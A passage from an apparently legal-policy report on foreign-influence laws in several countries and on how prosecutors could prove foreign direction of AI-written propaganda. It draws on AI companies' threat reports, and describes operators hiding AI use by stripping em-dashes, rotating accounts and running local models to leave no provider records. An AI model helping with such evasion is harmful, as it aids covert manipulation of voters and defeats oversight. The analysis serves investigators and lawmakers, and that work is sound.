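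This could reduce what prosecutors have to prove. If the Home Secretary had designated Social Design Agency, one of the Moscow companies behind Doppelganger, prosecutors could focus on what a British publisher had done for it, without tracing each order to the Kremlin. As with American sanctions, the drawback is that a new contractor will not be on the list. The law firm Wiggin reports that Parliament added a defence of reasonable excuse for some conduct involving information, and that the security minister said the law did not put any journalist in jeopardy.

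*The Rycroft Review* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026), an independent report on foreign money and interference, called the problem persistent but its impact on British politics "difficult to ascertain". Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, says in *Revving up after Rycroft* that the review also raised ways to strengthen enforcement of the registration scheme.

### Australia: a disappointing register and a few convictions

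Australia has had a register since December 2018. It applies to people who try to influence Australian politics or government on behalf of foreign principals, which are foreign governments, political organisations, and the companies and individuals they control. Unlike FARA, it does not count an ordinary private company as a foreign principal, so investigators who trace an order only as far as a foreign consultancy have not yet shown that anyone had to register. Someone acts "on behalf of" a foreign principal if they act under an arrangement with it, in its service, at its request or under its direction, and both sides know or expect that the activity may happen.

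Parliament's intelligence committee reviewed the scheme in March 2024 and found serious flaws in its design and enforcement. It mainly objected that the register revealed little about the covert influence that had led Parliament to create it. Former prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, whose government had introduced the law, told the committee, in evident disbelief, that according to the register no organisation in Australia had any association with the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that cultivates allies abroad. Meanwhile, universities and former politicians with well-known foreign connections had to work out whether they needed to register.

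The government can also issue a "transparency notice", which declares an organisation to be related to a foreign government. The Attorney-General's Department issued a provisional notice on 30 April 2026, and a final one on 28 May, against Pravfond, a Russian foundation whose stated purpose is to protect the rights of Russians living abroad. People who work for Pravfond in Australia can no longer argue that it is independent of the Russian state, which settles one difficult part of attribution in advance. The notice doesn't block anything Pravfond publishes, and officials must still show that a particular Australian was acting for the foundation.

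The criminal offences are separate. Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or threatening conduct, on behalf of or in collaboration with a foreign principal, that is meant to influence politics or government. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 15 if the person was only reckless about the effect. Preparing to commit the offence carries up to 10 years.

Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman, was the first person convicted under Australia's foreign interference law, according to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions' *First criminal prosecution of foreign interference*. The Australian Federal Police's *First foreign interference guilty verdict* (2023) dates the verdict to 19 December 2023, five years after Parliament passed the law. Duong had arranged a donation of about A$37,000 to a Melbourne hospital and presented it alongside Alan Tudge, a government minister. Prosecutors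 said he hoped to cultivate Tudge in China's interests. They charged him with preparing to interfere, so they did not have to show that he had influenced Tudge or even tried to. A judge sentenced him to two years and nine months, with release after one year.

A jury has also convicted Alexander Csergo, a Sydney businessman, of reckless foreign interference for selling reports to two people he suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The conviction is a useful precedent for cases in which a local contractor has doubts about a client but keeps working for them, although Csergo was supplying information to foreigners rather than publishing to Australians. The offence's wording would cover a secretly sponsored news site, but neither case tested that.

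### Canada: a register that opened in August 2026

Canada passed its registry law, the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act, in June 2024 but did not bring it into force until 4 August 2026. Canada Gazette's *Order Fixing August 4, 2026 as the Day on Which Part 4* (2026) applies it to federal, provincial, territorial and municipal politics. The parts covering Indigenous governments are not yet in force.

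Canada requires a person to register an arrangement with a foreign principal within 14 days if it involves any of three activities aimed at Canadian politics or government. Fasken's *Canada's Foreign Agent Registry is Here* (2026) lists these as communicating with public office holders, spreading information by any means, and distributing money, items or services. The arrangement can be looser than the one Section 951 requires, because it covers work done under a foreign principal's direction or merely "in association with" it, according to the Federation of Law Societies of Canada's *Notice to the Profession*. The two sides must still have an understanding. An official told Parliament that people who decide to say something "on their own without talking to anybody" have nothing to register, according to openparliament.ca.

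Canada Gazette's *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026) require registrants to list every social media account they use, the groups and channels those accounts manage, and the newspapers, stations or websites that carry their content. The public can see these lists, so a reader could discover that a local paper had carried a foreign government's articles even if the paper's editor never knew their source. The regulations do not require copies of the articles, and the public register leaves out how much the foreign principal paid, which was among the most revealing details in Clock Tower X's American filings.

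These rules could be quite useful against automated accounts. An operator running thousands of them would have to list each username and report changes within 14 days. Dishonest operators will not comply, but an investigator who finds one unlisted account can prove a violation without analysing what it posted. The rule requiring registrants to name everyone who carries out influence activities would reveal less, because a campaign run with language models would involve few people.

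The commissioner who runs the registry, Anton Boegman, can impose penalties of between C$250 and C$1 million without a criminal trial, though serious cases can still be prosecuted. In setting the amount, he must consider whether a violation was "intentional or inadvertent", which implies that he can penalise an honest mistake. He can also reduce or waive the penalty for someone who agrees to comply, and can investigate violations and report on them publicly (Carolino, 2026, *Federal government launches foreign influence public registry*). These powers give Canada a practical way to deal with a careless local publisher, which the United States largely lacks after *Wynn*.

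Early registration has been low. Only two registrations were public on 6 October 2026, three days after the deadline for existing arrangements, according to The Canadian Press' *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows* (2026). About 30 more submissions had arrived over the weekend and were awaiting checks, but the government had predicted about 1,767 registrants a year. Boegman told MPs that the requirements were new and that he expected numbers to rise. Two months of operation is too short to judge the law, though Australia's experience gives some reason for doubt.

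The registry faced its first political test almost immediately, in Alberta's referendum, scheduled for 19 October. On 22 September, the Office of the Foreign Influence Commissioner of Canada's *Statement from Commissioner Boegman regarding influence activities in the Alberta referendum* (2026) acknowledged concerns about foreign influence on the vote. The office had contacted people who might need to register, but anyone whose arrangement began before August could lawfully wait until 3 October, about two weeks before the vote.

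The same 2024 legislation made it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to covertly try to influence Canadian politics at a foreign entity's direction, for its benefit or in association with it. Prosecutors must show that the person knowingly acted in a surreptitious or deceptive way, so the offence, like its British counterpart, is hard to use against a publisher whom the sponsor has also deceived.

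### Singapore: blocking without a conviction

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, passed in October 2021, lets the government act before it has identified an agent. The Minister for Home Affairs can order a platform or internet provider to block content or restrict an account. The minister need only suspect that someone is communicating online on behalf of a foreign principal and believe that an order would be in the public interest. The content does not have to be false, and the person who posted it does not have to know who was behind it.

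Singapore's government first used its power to restrict accounts in July 2024, when it ordered five social media companies to block 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. Most of the accounts had posted videos that spring about Singapore's change of prime minister, and many of the videos alleged that China controlled the country's leaders. Unlike American prosecutors, the government didn't need a local agent or a sanctions violation to act.

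Three months later the government used broadcasting law, rather than the 2021 Act, to block ten websites that posed as Singaporean news or information services. As Doppelganger showed, blocked sites can be replaced, and an operator with a language model can fill a replacement within a day. Singapore can issue another order just as quickly, but the content remains available outside Singapore.

The Act also allows officials to designate "politically significant persons", who must then report large political donations and foreign affiliations. In February 2024 the government designated Philip Chan, a businessman and naturalised citizen from Hong Kong who had attended China's annual political meetings. It said he had shown he was susceptible to foreign influence. The government did not charge him with a crime, and he could continue to speak.

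Critics of Singapore's law mainly object that the minister decides who is a foreign proxy and courts have little power to check the decision. Appeals go to a three-member tribunal led by a Supreme Court judge, and ordinary judges can review only whether the government followed the correct procedure. The opposition Workers' Party wanted appeals to go to the High Court and voted against the law. Human Rights Watch and Reporters Without Borders warned that its vague terms could cover independent journalists and activists who work with foreigners. The government replied that these cases depend on secret intelligence that could not be disclosed in open court.

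That answer supports closed hearings more than it supports the low threshold for acting, because a tribunal could examine secret evidence and still require the minister to prove a foreign link. So far the minister has mostly used the powers against networks abroad, where the risk to local speech is small. The risk would be much greater if the minister blocked a Singaporean publisher on suspicion alone.

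### Taiwan: proving the instruction

Taiwan faces more of this activity than any other country here. Its legislators passed the Anti-Infiltration Act on 31 December 2019, eleven days before a presidential election. The Act makes certain political acts a crime if someone does them on instructions from, on commission from or with funding from a hostile foreign power, which in practice means China. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million.

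Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act prohibits political donations, election campaigning, lobbying and disrupting public meetings for a hostile power, even if the person is open about the connection. In the United States, registering would make the same conduct lawful. The opposition Kuomintang objected that the Act's wording was vague and could endanger ordinary Taiwanese with business in China.

The list of acts leaves out ordinary propaganda. A Taiwanese site that runs articles from China about how weak American support is may not be campaigning for anyone if it does so months before any vote. Prosecutors therefore need to prove both the Chinese instruction and the electoral purpose.

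Many of the cases have concerned subsidised trips to China before the elections of January 2024. Prosecutors said Chinese officials had subsidised travel for local community leaders and their neighbours and had encouraged them to vote for particular candidates. Courts have convicted some organisers and acquitted others. In the acquittals, prosecutors typically lacked evidence connecting the subsidy to the vote, since a cheap holiday and a speech about friendship across the strait do not prove an agreement to campaign. A paid article would raise the same problem. Prosecutors might easily prove both the payment from a Chinese office and the praise for a candidate, but a court would still want to know whether the payment was the reason for the praise.

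Taiwan's government can act more easily against non-citizens. In March 2025 it revoked the residence permit of a Chinese-born influencer known as Yaya, who was married to a Taiwanese man and had posted videos supporting unification by force. Officials did not have to prove that Beijing had asked for the videos, because they treated the content as a threat to national security. This made the case quick, but the government punished her for what she said, which foreign agent laws are supposed to avoid.

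### What each law requires

| Law or power | Knowledge required | Target | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: registration scheme | Knew, or ought reasonably to have known, the nature of the arrangement | Person with the arrangement | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Britain: foreign interference | Ought reasonably to have known of the foreign power; intent or recklessness about the effect; any misrepresentation must be knowing or intended | Individual or organisation, in Britain or abroad | Beyond reasonable doubt |
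| Britain: bribery | Agreed to take a reward for acting improperly | Person in a position of trust | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Britain: designation | None | Organisation | Home Secretary's reasonable belief |
| Australia: register | Knew of the duty to register, or was reckless about it | Person acting for a foreign principal | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Australia: foreign interference | Intent or recklessness | Person acting for or with a foreign principal | Beyond reasonable doubt |
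| Canada: registry | An understanding with the foreign principal; the breach itself may be inadvertent | Individual or organisation | Commissioner's finding for a penalty; beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction |
| Singapore: blocking order | None | Content, accounts and platforms | Minister's suspicion and view of the public interest |
| Taiwan: Anti-Infiltration Act | Knew of the hostile power's instruction, commission or funding | Person carrying out a listed political act | Beyond reasonable doubt |

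## From account takedown to conviction: how strong the evidence of foreign direction must be

A Singaporean minister can have an account blocked on suspicion, but an American jury needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone of acting as a foreign agent. Most decisions about covert influence require a standard of proof between these two, and evidence that is more than enough for one decision can be far too weak for another.

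In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences that included Americans. Their politics changed from one audience to the next, which suggested paying clients, and some articles seemed to serve someone with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic banned the agency but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. It found no evidence that a government had directed them, so prosecutors with only these findings could not bring a Section 951 case. Under FARA, LKM would itself count as a foreign principal, but prosecutors would still need to identify an agent in the United States.

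### Who decides, and how sure they must be

| Decision | Who makes it | What they must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | AI or social media company | A breach of the company's rules | Loss of the account |
| Intelligence assessment | Intelligence agencies | A judgement, held with low, moderate or high confidence | Warnings, diplomacy, further investigation |
| Sanctions | Mainly the Treasury | Reasonable grounds | Frozen assets and a ban on dealings with Americans |
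| Search or seizure | Judge, usually hearing only the government | Probable cause | Access to records, or loss of a domain |
| Civil FARA order | Judge | More likely than not | Order to register |
| Conviction | Jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, a fine or probation |

The order is only approximate, because an intelligence assessment can rest on far better evidence than a sanctions decision. A company's ban need not involve a foreign sponsor. For example, Anthropic removed an account that produced political tweets in batches of 50 for a campaign that appeared to be entirely Kenyan.

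American intelligence agencies use confidence levels to describe the quality of their sources and reasoning, and even high confidence leaves room for error. In the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Moderate confidence in a defendant's guilt would not be enough for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

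AI companies now use similar language. Anthropic linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. In another case, a user tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs' contacts in Syria. Anthropic judged, with only low confidence, that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's "high confidence" would meet an intelligence agency's standard.

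The Treasury can impose sanctions without first proving its case in court. Officials compile a record, which can include press reports, hearsay and classified intelligence. If the target sues, a judge reviews whether the decision was reasonable on that record, rather than deciding afresh whether the target worked for a foreign state.

A search or seizure warrant requires a judge's approval. The Constitution also requires "probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", as quoted in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026). In practice, probable cause means a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, or that the property is connected to one. The FBI could therefore seize Doppelganger's domains based partly on an inference about where the money for them came from.

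In a civil FARA suit, the government has to show that the defendant is more likely than not an agent. The two leading cases offer little guidance on how much evidence that takes, because the documents against the Irish Northern Aid Committee and RM Broadcasting were clear enough for judges to rule without a trial.

Criminal prosecutors have to prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt, so strong evidence that Russia ran a campaign cannot make up for weak evidence that the defendant agreed to take part in it.

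### Attributing a network and convicting a person

In August 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. It also reports signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles on its behalf. OpenAI could not determine how these people were connected to the operators in Russia.

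If one of them had been working in the United States, prosecutors would have needed to prove that missing connection. Better evidence about the Russian accounts would not show whether the person was running the institute for Russia or had accepted an unpaid title from an organisation that looked respectable.

The Emirati operation raises a similar question. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches. A file of standing instructions named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. The file is good evidence about the sponsor, but Anthropic does not establish what the two speakers knew.

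Prosecutors had evidence of both kinds against Omali Yeshitela and his colleagues. Ionov's iCloud account connected him to the Russian state, and an FBI agent testified that the FSB had given Ionov a "certificate of merit" for his assistance. The Party members' own accounts showed what they had agreed to do for him. On appeal the defendants conceded, according to Pryor, that they had entered a voluntary "agreement" with the Russians, though they still denied being Russia's agents. Few publishers are likely to concede such an agreement.

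### Evidence that AI weakens

Investigators have long looked for language errors, but a good language model can remove them. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. They did not use it for the institute's website, though, where an article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany, so a machine had probably translated the article from Russian or a related language. Even a clear slip like this shows only what language someone was working in, and many Russian speakers have nothing to do with the Russian government.

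A model's writing style can also be a clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news sites and sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A site in Ghana published one article with the dashes stripped out, which garbled the text.

Research on detecting AI-written text gives mixed results. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, showed 300 articles to five such users, whose majority verdict was wrong about only one. Software has done much worse on some kinds of writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written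 for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but this kind of error is worrying because a foreign agent case will often involve people writing in a second language.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to prove foreign direction. It could show that a model wrote an article, but not who asked for it or why, and many ordinary newsrooms and marketing firms use the same models.

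AI also makes reused text harder to find, as DC Weekly's rewritten articles showed. LKM's network rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The connection between its sites became visible in September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Software could easily have spread the articles over a week and varied the wording more.

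Posting times once suggested when an operator was at work, and therefore roughly where. Scheduling software weakened this clue long before language models, and AI makes full automation easier. Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh who generated false news in fixed batches and used a script to schedule videos a month ahead. The times when operators type prompts may be more revealing. OpenAI noted that one set of accounts seeking information about Americans was mostly active during business hours in mainland China.

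### Evidence that AI leaves mostly intact

Domains and servers remain useful evidence. LKM registered its sites from France within ten weeks and ran them all through one web deployment, whose identifier connected them to a single account. AI could eventually weaken this evidence too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to choose and register domains and set up the servers behind its phishing emails. An influence operation could use the same method to give every site a different host and registration date.

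Payments are harder to eliminate through automation, because the sponsor's money still has to reach the people doing the work. They are also the evidence AI companies are least likely to see. One user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, including one with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI could see the proposal but found no sign that the activities it described had been carried out. A bank record would be far better evidence that someone had bought the service.

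Private messages remain the best evidence of direction when a person sends the instructions, as in the WeChat messages that the Justice Department cited against Eileen Wang. Defendants can now object that such messages were faked with AI, since a model can invent a convincing conversation and image software can turn it into a screenshot. Prosecutors can answer this by getting the same messages from both people's accounts or from the company that carried them.

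AI reduces the number of potential witnesses, though perhaps less than one might expect. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement described 300 people working on influence operations in a single province. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write contracts for staff at a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and to score their articles. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". A journalist who signed one would struggle to deny knowing about the Russian connection, and could testify about who asked for the signature.

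### What prompts can prove

The operator in the Central African Republic also left evidence with Anthropic. Provider records are the account data, prompts and outputs held by the company whose model someone used. They can show how a campaign was planned, which social media companies and readers seldom see.

In October 2025 the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on X and two other platforms, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. These posts showed that someone had acted on the intention expressed in the prompts, although other claims in the user's reports could not be checked.

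Prompts can also record instructions from a superior. The user who wrote for African news sites pasted in comments in Russian, including detailed edits, and attributed them to a manager. Such comments would have been strong evidence of direction if a local editor had received them directly. Three Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but then told Claude where they worked. Anthropic used these remarks, official document footers and public sources to link them to state propaganda bodies.

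Exact text matches can connect a ChatGPT account to published posts. A Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, with view counts ranging from 57 to more than 150,000. Anyone looking only at X would have seen six people with different opinions. But OpenAI could not establish how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to those accounts.

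Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation is live. This is a serious gap for foreign agent cases, because the local intermediary usually gets involved after the text leaves the model. In one campaign, regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published articles defending a Russian accused of leading a cult, but OpenAI could not confirm how the sites came to accept them. Their editors might have taken money, followed instructions or simply liked a free article. Investigators cannot tell which from the prompts unless the operator discussed the editors with the model.

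Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has an even larger gap. It describes influence operators using Google's Gemini model to draft articles and other material, but Google had not found that material in circulation. The report therefore documents attempts at propaganda, without evidence that an American intermediary published any of it.

Investigators also have to connect an account to a person. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that sell anonymous access to leading models and automatically replace blocked accounts. When operators use these services, the model provider may know only the reseller. Operators can also divide their work among AI companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that used other firms'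 AI tools to make videos.

Outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence, and the companies choose which cases to publish and may have an interest in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, a complaint that directly affects OpenAI's business. The company thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients. It could not establish the exact affiliation of a second group, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts it identified attracted little or no engagement. The findings may well be right, but they are not evidence against Americans who make the same complaint about data centres.

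In court, prosecutors would need the original records, not just a company's published summary, along with proof that the records were authentic and evidence of who had been using the account.

### How investigators get the records

Investigators normally need a search warrant to get prompts from an AI provider. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act, the federal law protecting emails and similar records, covers prompts and the model's replies. Courts have long treated the words people type into a search engine as the contents of a communication, even though only a computer receives them. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before handing over this content. xAI's policy is less clear, but the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's model. Investigators can get many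 subscriber and payment details more easily, because the Act requires only a subpoena for them.

Investigators can sometimes trace a prompt back to an unknown user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse case. The suspect had told an undercover agent about specific prompts and ChatGPT's replies. The government used those details to request the associated account from OpenAI, which supplied a spreadsheet of data.

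The same method could help trace a covert article. If a local site published a model's output unchanged, investigators could ask the provider which account generated it. A long, distinctive text would be unlikely to match the wrong person. But a demand to identify everyone who asked for arguments against a tariff would also expose journalists, students and lawful campaigners. Pfefferkorn warns that such "reverse" warrants can be unconstitutionally broad, and OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts unambiguously.

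Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes the constitutional protection of chatbot conversations as an open question. In *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they get a phone user's location history from a company. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. *Chatrie* makes it harder to argue that people lose all privacy in data they give to a company, but the case concerned location data, not conversations.

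In February 2026, however, a judge rejected a claim of legal privilege by a defendant named Heppner, who had used Claude to work on his defence. The judge ruled this way partly because users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly available AI platform, according to Jones Day's *Defendant's Communications with Generative AI Are Not Privileged* (2026). The ruling concerned privilege, so it does not remove the need for a warrant.

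The FBI did not need Anthropic's help to get records of the chats in that case. Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026) reports that agents found them among the documents and devices they seized when they arrested Heppner. Agents could recover chats the same way from an American site owner's laptop, but they could not seize the laptop of a contractor in Moscow.

Chats are harder to obtain in civil cases. *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that the Stored Communications Act limits the use of civil subpoenas to get them from providers. In a FARA suit, the Justice Department would probably have to demand them from the defendant, who might already have deleted them.

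### Models that leave no provider records

Operators who run a downloaded model themselves, as the CopyCop network did, never send their prompts to a provider. OpenAI reports that the Chinese law enforcement operation systematically used local models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and became visible largely because one user asked ChatGPT for help with reports.

The prompts may still exist on the operator's machine or a rented server. American investigators can get a warrant to search a server in the United States, but they usually need a foreign government's cooperation to search one abroad. Russia or China is unlikely to help with an operation it is sponsoring. The same problem arises when a Chinese company hosts the model, because an American warrant can't reach the company's records, even if they are complete.

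Published threat reports therefore give a skewed picture of these operations. They describe people who were caught using an American company's model and include much less about operators careful enough to avoid detection.

### When the best evidence is secret

An intelligence agency might use an intercepted call or an informant in a contractor's office to identify who directed a campaign. Prosecutors cannot ask a jury to convict on evidence that the defendant never sees, so they must either disclose that intelligence or make their case without it.

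The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 is designed to settle such disputes before trial. The defence must say which classified information it expects to disclose, and the judge can decide in a closed hearing what is relevant. The government may offer an unclassified summary or admit certain facts instead. The judge will accept this substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the substitute falls short and the Attorney General still refuses to release the original, the judge can dismiss charges.

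Bijan Rafiekian's trial shows how a summary can help the defence. Jurors learned that the government had several pieces of information about Turkey's influence efforts and about Ekim Alptekin's relationship with Michael Flynn, Rafiekian's business partner, but that none of it mentioned Rafiekian or their firm. This information supported the claim that Turkey was trying to influence American policy, but not the claim that Rafiekian had agreed to help.

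The need to keep evidence secret can also weaken a prosecution shortly before trial, as it did in the Concord case. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to sanctions, because the Treasury can show classified evidence to a reviewing judge without giving it to the target.

Prosecutors can sometimes use intelligence as a lead and then build the case from ordinary records. In the RT bot farm investigation, the FBI started with another agency's tip but relied on records it could describe publicly. An AI provider's records could serve the same purpose, since a jury can read a defendant's prompts without learning about an intercepted call. If the operator ran the model on a machine in Moscow, prosecutors may have no provider records and only the intercept.

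## Where automated production leaves a gap in the law

Even with complete evidence, prosecutors can convict only people whose conduct meets every element of an offence. An invented example helps show who those people would be when AI writes the content. It borrows features of the real cases but matches no known campaign.

An official at a foreign government's information agency wants to turn American farming towns against a trade measure. The official pays a contractor in a third country, who uses an AI system to write 5,000 articles a month. Three American marketing firms place the articles on 60 local news sites and supply them to 20 commentators. One firm knows that a foreign government is paying, while the other two think the contractor represents private exporters. The site owners believe they are selling advertising space. The commentators already oppose the measure and use whatever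 they like from the articles, and some also take a fee. Nobody registers as a foreign agent or notifies the Attorney General.

The table gives the likely result for each participant if prosecutors could prove all of this.

| Participant | FARA | Section 951 | Conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official abroad | Not an agent | Not an agent | Yes, but out of reach |
| Contractor abroad | Arguable | No | Yes, but out of reach |
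| AI system | Not a person | Not an individual | Cannot agree to anything |
| Firm that knows | Yes | Yes, for staff who agreed to take direction | Yes |
| Firms told the client is private | Probably must register; hard to prove a crime | No | No |
| Site owner told it is advertising | Might have to register; probably no crime | No | No |
| Paid commentator | Might have to register; probably no crime | No | No |
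| Unpaid commentator | Probably not an agent | No | No |

### The official and the contractor

The official is part of the foreign principal, and both laws place their duties on the agent. Prosecutors could still charge the official with conspiracy, as they charged the two FSB officers in the African People's Socialist Party case. An agreement with the contractor to use unregistered Americans would be enough, once either the official or the contractor had acted on it. But the official would be just as unlikely to appear in court.

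The contractor is a foreign principal in its dealings with the marketing firms, but it may also be an agent of the government that pays it. The *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* (U.S. Congress, 1938) defines an agent to include someone who acts within the United States "directly or through any other person". A contractor that has never sent anyone to America could therefore be acting there through the three firms. Prosecutors could not make this argument against operations that ran their own websites from Moscow.

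Without it, they would need the Justice Department's view that a website is "within the United States" if Americans can see it. Covington's *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms* (2023) points out that this view would cover any public website. A September 2024 opinion in ICNL's digest suggests one limit. It excused a consultant from registering because the work would take place entirely abroad and the intended audience was not in the United States. That limit would not help this contractor, whose articles are for Americans.

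Even if a court called the contractor an agent, readers might see no label on the articles, because FARA's labelling duty applies only to an agent who is a "person within the United States" and the contractor is abroad. Section 951 fits even less well, because it requires an individual who agrees to operate within the United States, and the contractor's staff have agreed to work from their own country.

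### The AI system

The AI system that writes every article commits no offence. FARA's definition of "person" "includes" individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations. The word "includes" leaves some room for additions, but everything on the list is a human being or a group of them. A conspiracy needs at least two people who actually agree. Pryor cites a rule that an informant who aims to frustrate a conspiracy cannot be a member of it. A defendant who had dealt only with a language model could argue that the model does not count as a member either.

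In practice, it matters more whether the system's acts count as its operator's. No court or agency appears to have decided this under FARA or Section 951. The Justice Department is unlikely to be the first. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it gives opinions only on actual plans and only when someone involved requests one, which a covert operator will not do. The closest opinion may be one from 2023 about an American company that runs a software platform for subscribers. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinion Extends FARA to Online Networks and Service Providers* discusses its implications for platforms that give foreign governments tailored support. But the 2023 opinion concerns what a company does for its customers, not decisions that software makes by itself.

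A court would probably treat the AI system as a tool. Federal criminal law already punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they performed it themselves. Whether the system counts as a tool matters little for the articles, because the offence is failing to register and prosecutors do not have to attribute each of the 5,000 texts. It would matter more if the system also chose whom to approach and what to ask of them.

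### The marketing firms

The firm that knows a government is behind the campaign is the easiest to prosecute. In one opinion, the Department of Justice concluded that a company's contracted public relations and social media marketing for three foreign organisations would be done at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The firm in the example would also lose the commercial exemptions, because a government directs the campaign. The Act makes the firm's officers and directors personally responsible for getting it to register, and dissolving the firm does not end that duty.

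Section 951 applies only to individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge the employees who agreed to take the foreign government's direction. Those employees would probably rely on the exception for a "legal commercial transaction". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of terms* limits that exception to sales that the law does not prohibit. Prosecutors could reply that FARA prohibits the firm from selling publicity to a foreign government without registering, so the transaction was not legal.

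The other two firms probably have to register as well, because the exporters they think they are helping would also be foreign principals. But the firms could plausibly have believed that a commercial exemption applied, which makes a wilful violation hard to prove. They have not agreed to take direction from any government.

### The site owners and the commentators

If the 60 sites shared the articles equally, each would run about 83 a month, or fewer than three a day. American news outlets can sell advertising and still qualify for FARA's exclusion. An owner might also cite a January 2023 opinion that exempted an American company from registering for its work for a foreign politician. According to the law firm Willkie, the test was whether the company had "insight into or ability to affect the content of" the politician's message. An owner who sold a slot and never looked at what ran in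 it would have a good argument for exemption under that test.

The judge in the RM Broadcasting case took almost the opposite approach, treating the company's promise not to change the programmes as a sign that it was an agent. The two positions are compatible because the 2023 opinion applied a commercial exemption that the judge never considered. But that exemption covers only non-political work, and an owner who had read some of the 83 articles about a trade measure would struggle to describe them as non-political.

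Under the Department of Justice's 2020 guidance, the question for the commentators is whether a person "is not simply stating his or her own views" but is acting as the foreign principal's agent or alter ego. The guidance gives the example of Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, who lobbied American officials and accepted a loan of at least $200,000 from Libya. Billy Carter may sincerely have wanted better relations between the two countries, but the department considered him obligated because of the money.

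A commentator's fee would count in a similar way, even though it came through a marketing firm. An unpaid commentator who repeated an argument they liked is probably not an agent. Neither commentator has knowingly agreed to work for a government. If either had, the Eleventh Circuit's ruling would make their long-held opinions a poor defence.

### Why so few people are liable

The campaign involves 83 American people and companies, but prosecutors could probably convict only one firm and its staff. This is mainly because most of the people who know that a foreign government is behind the campaign are abroad, and most of those an American court can reach believe otherwise.

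Automation adds to this by reducing the number of people who have agreed to take part. A contractor that produced 5,000 articles a month by hand would need writers, editors and managers, and Section 951 could apply to any of them who came to the United States to run the campaign. When a model does their work, prosecutors can't charge the contractor itself under Section 951 instead, because the regulations limit "agent" to individuals.

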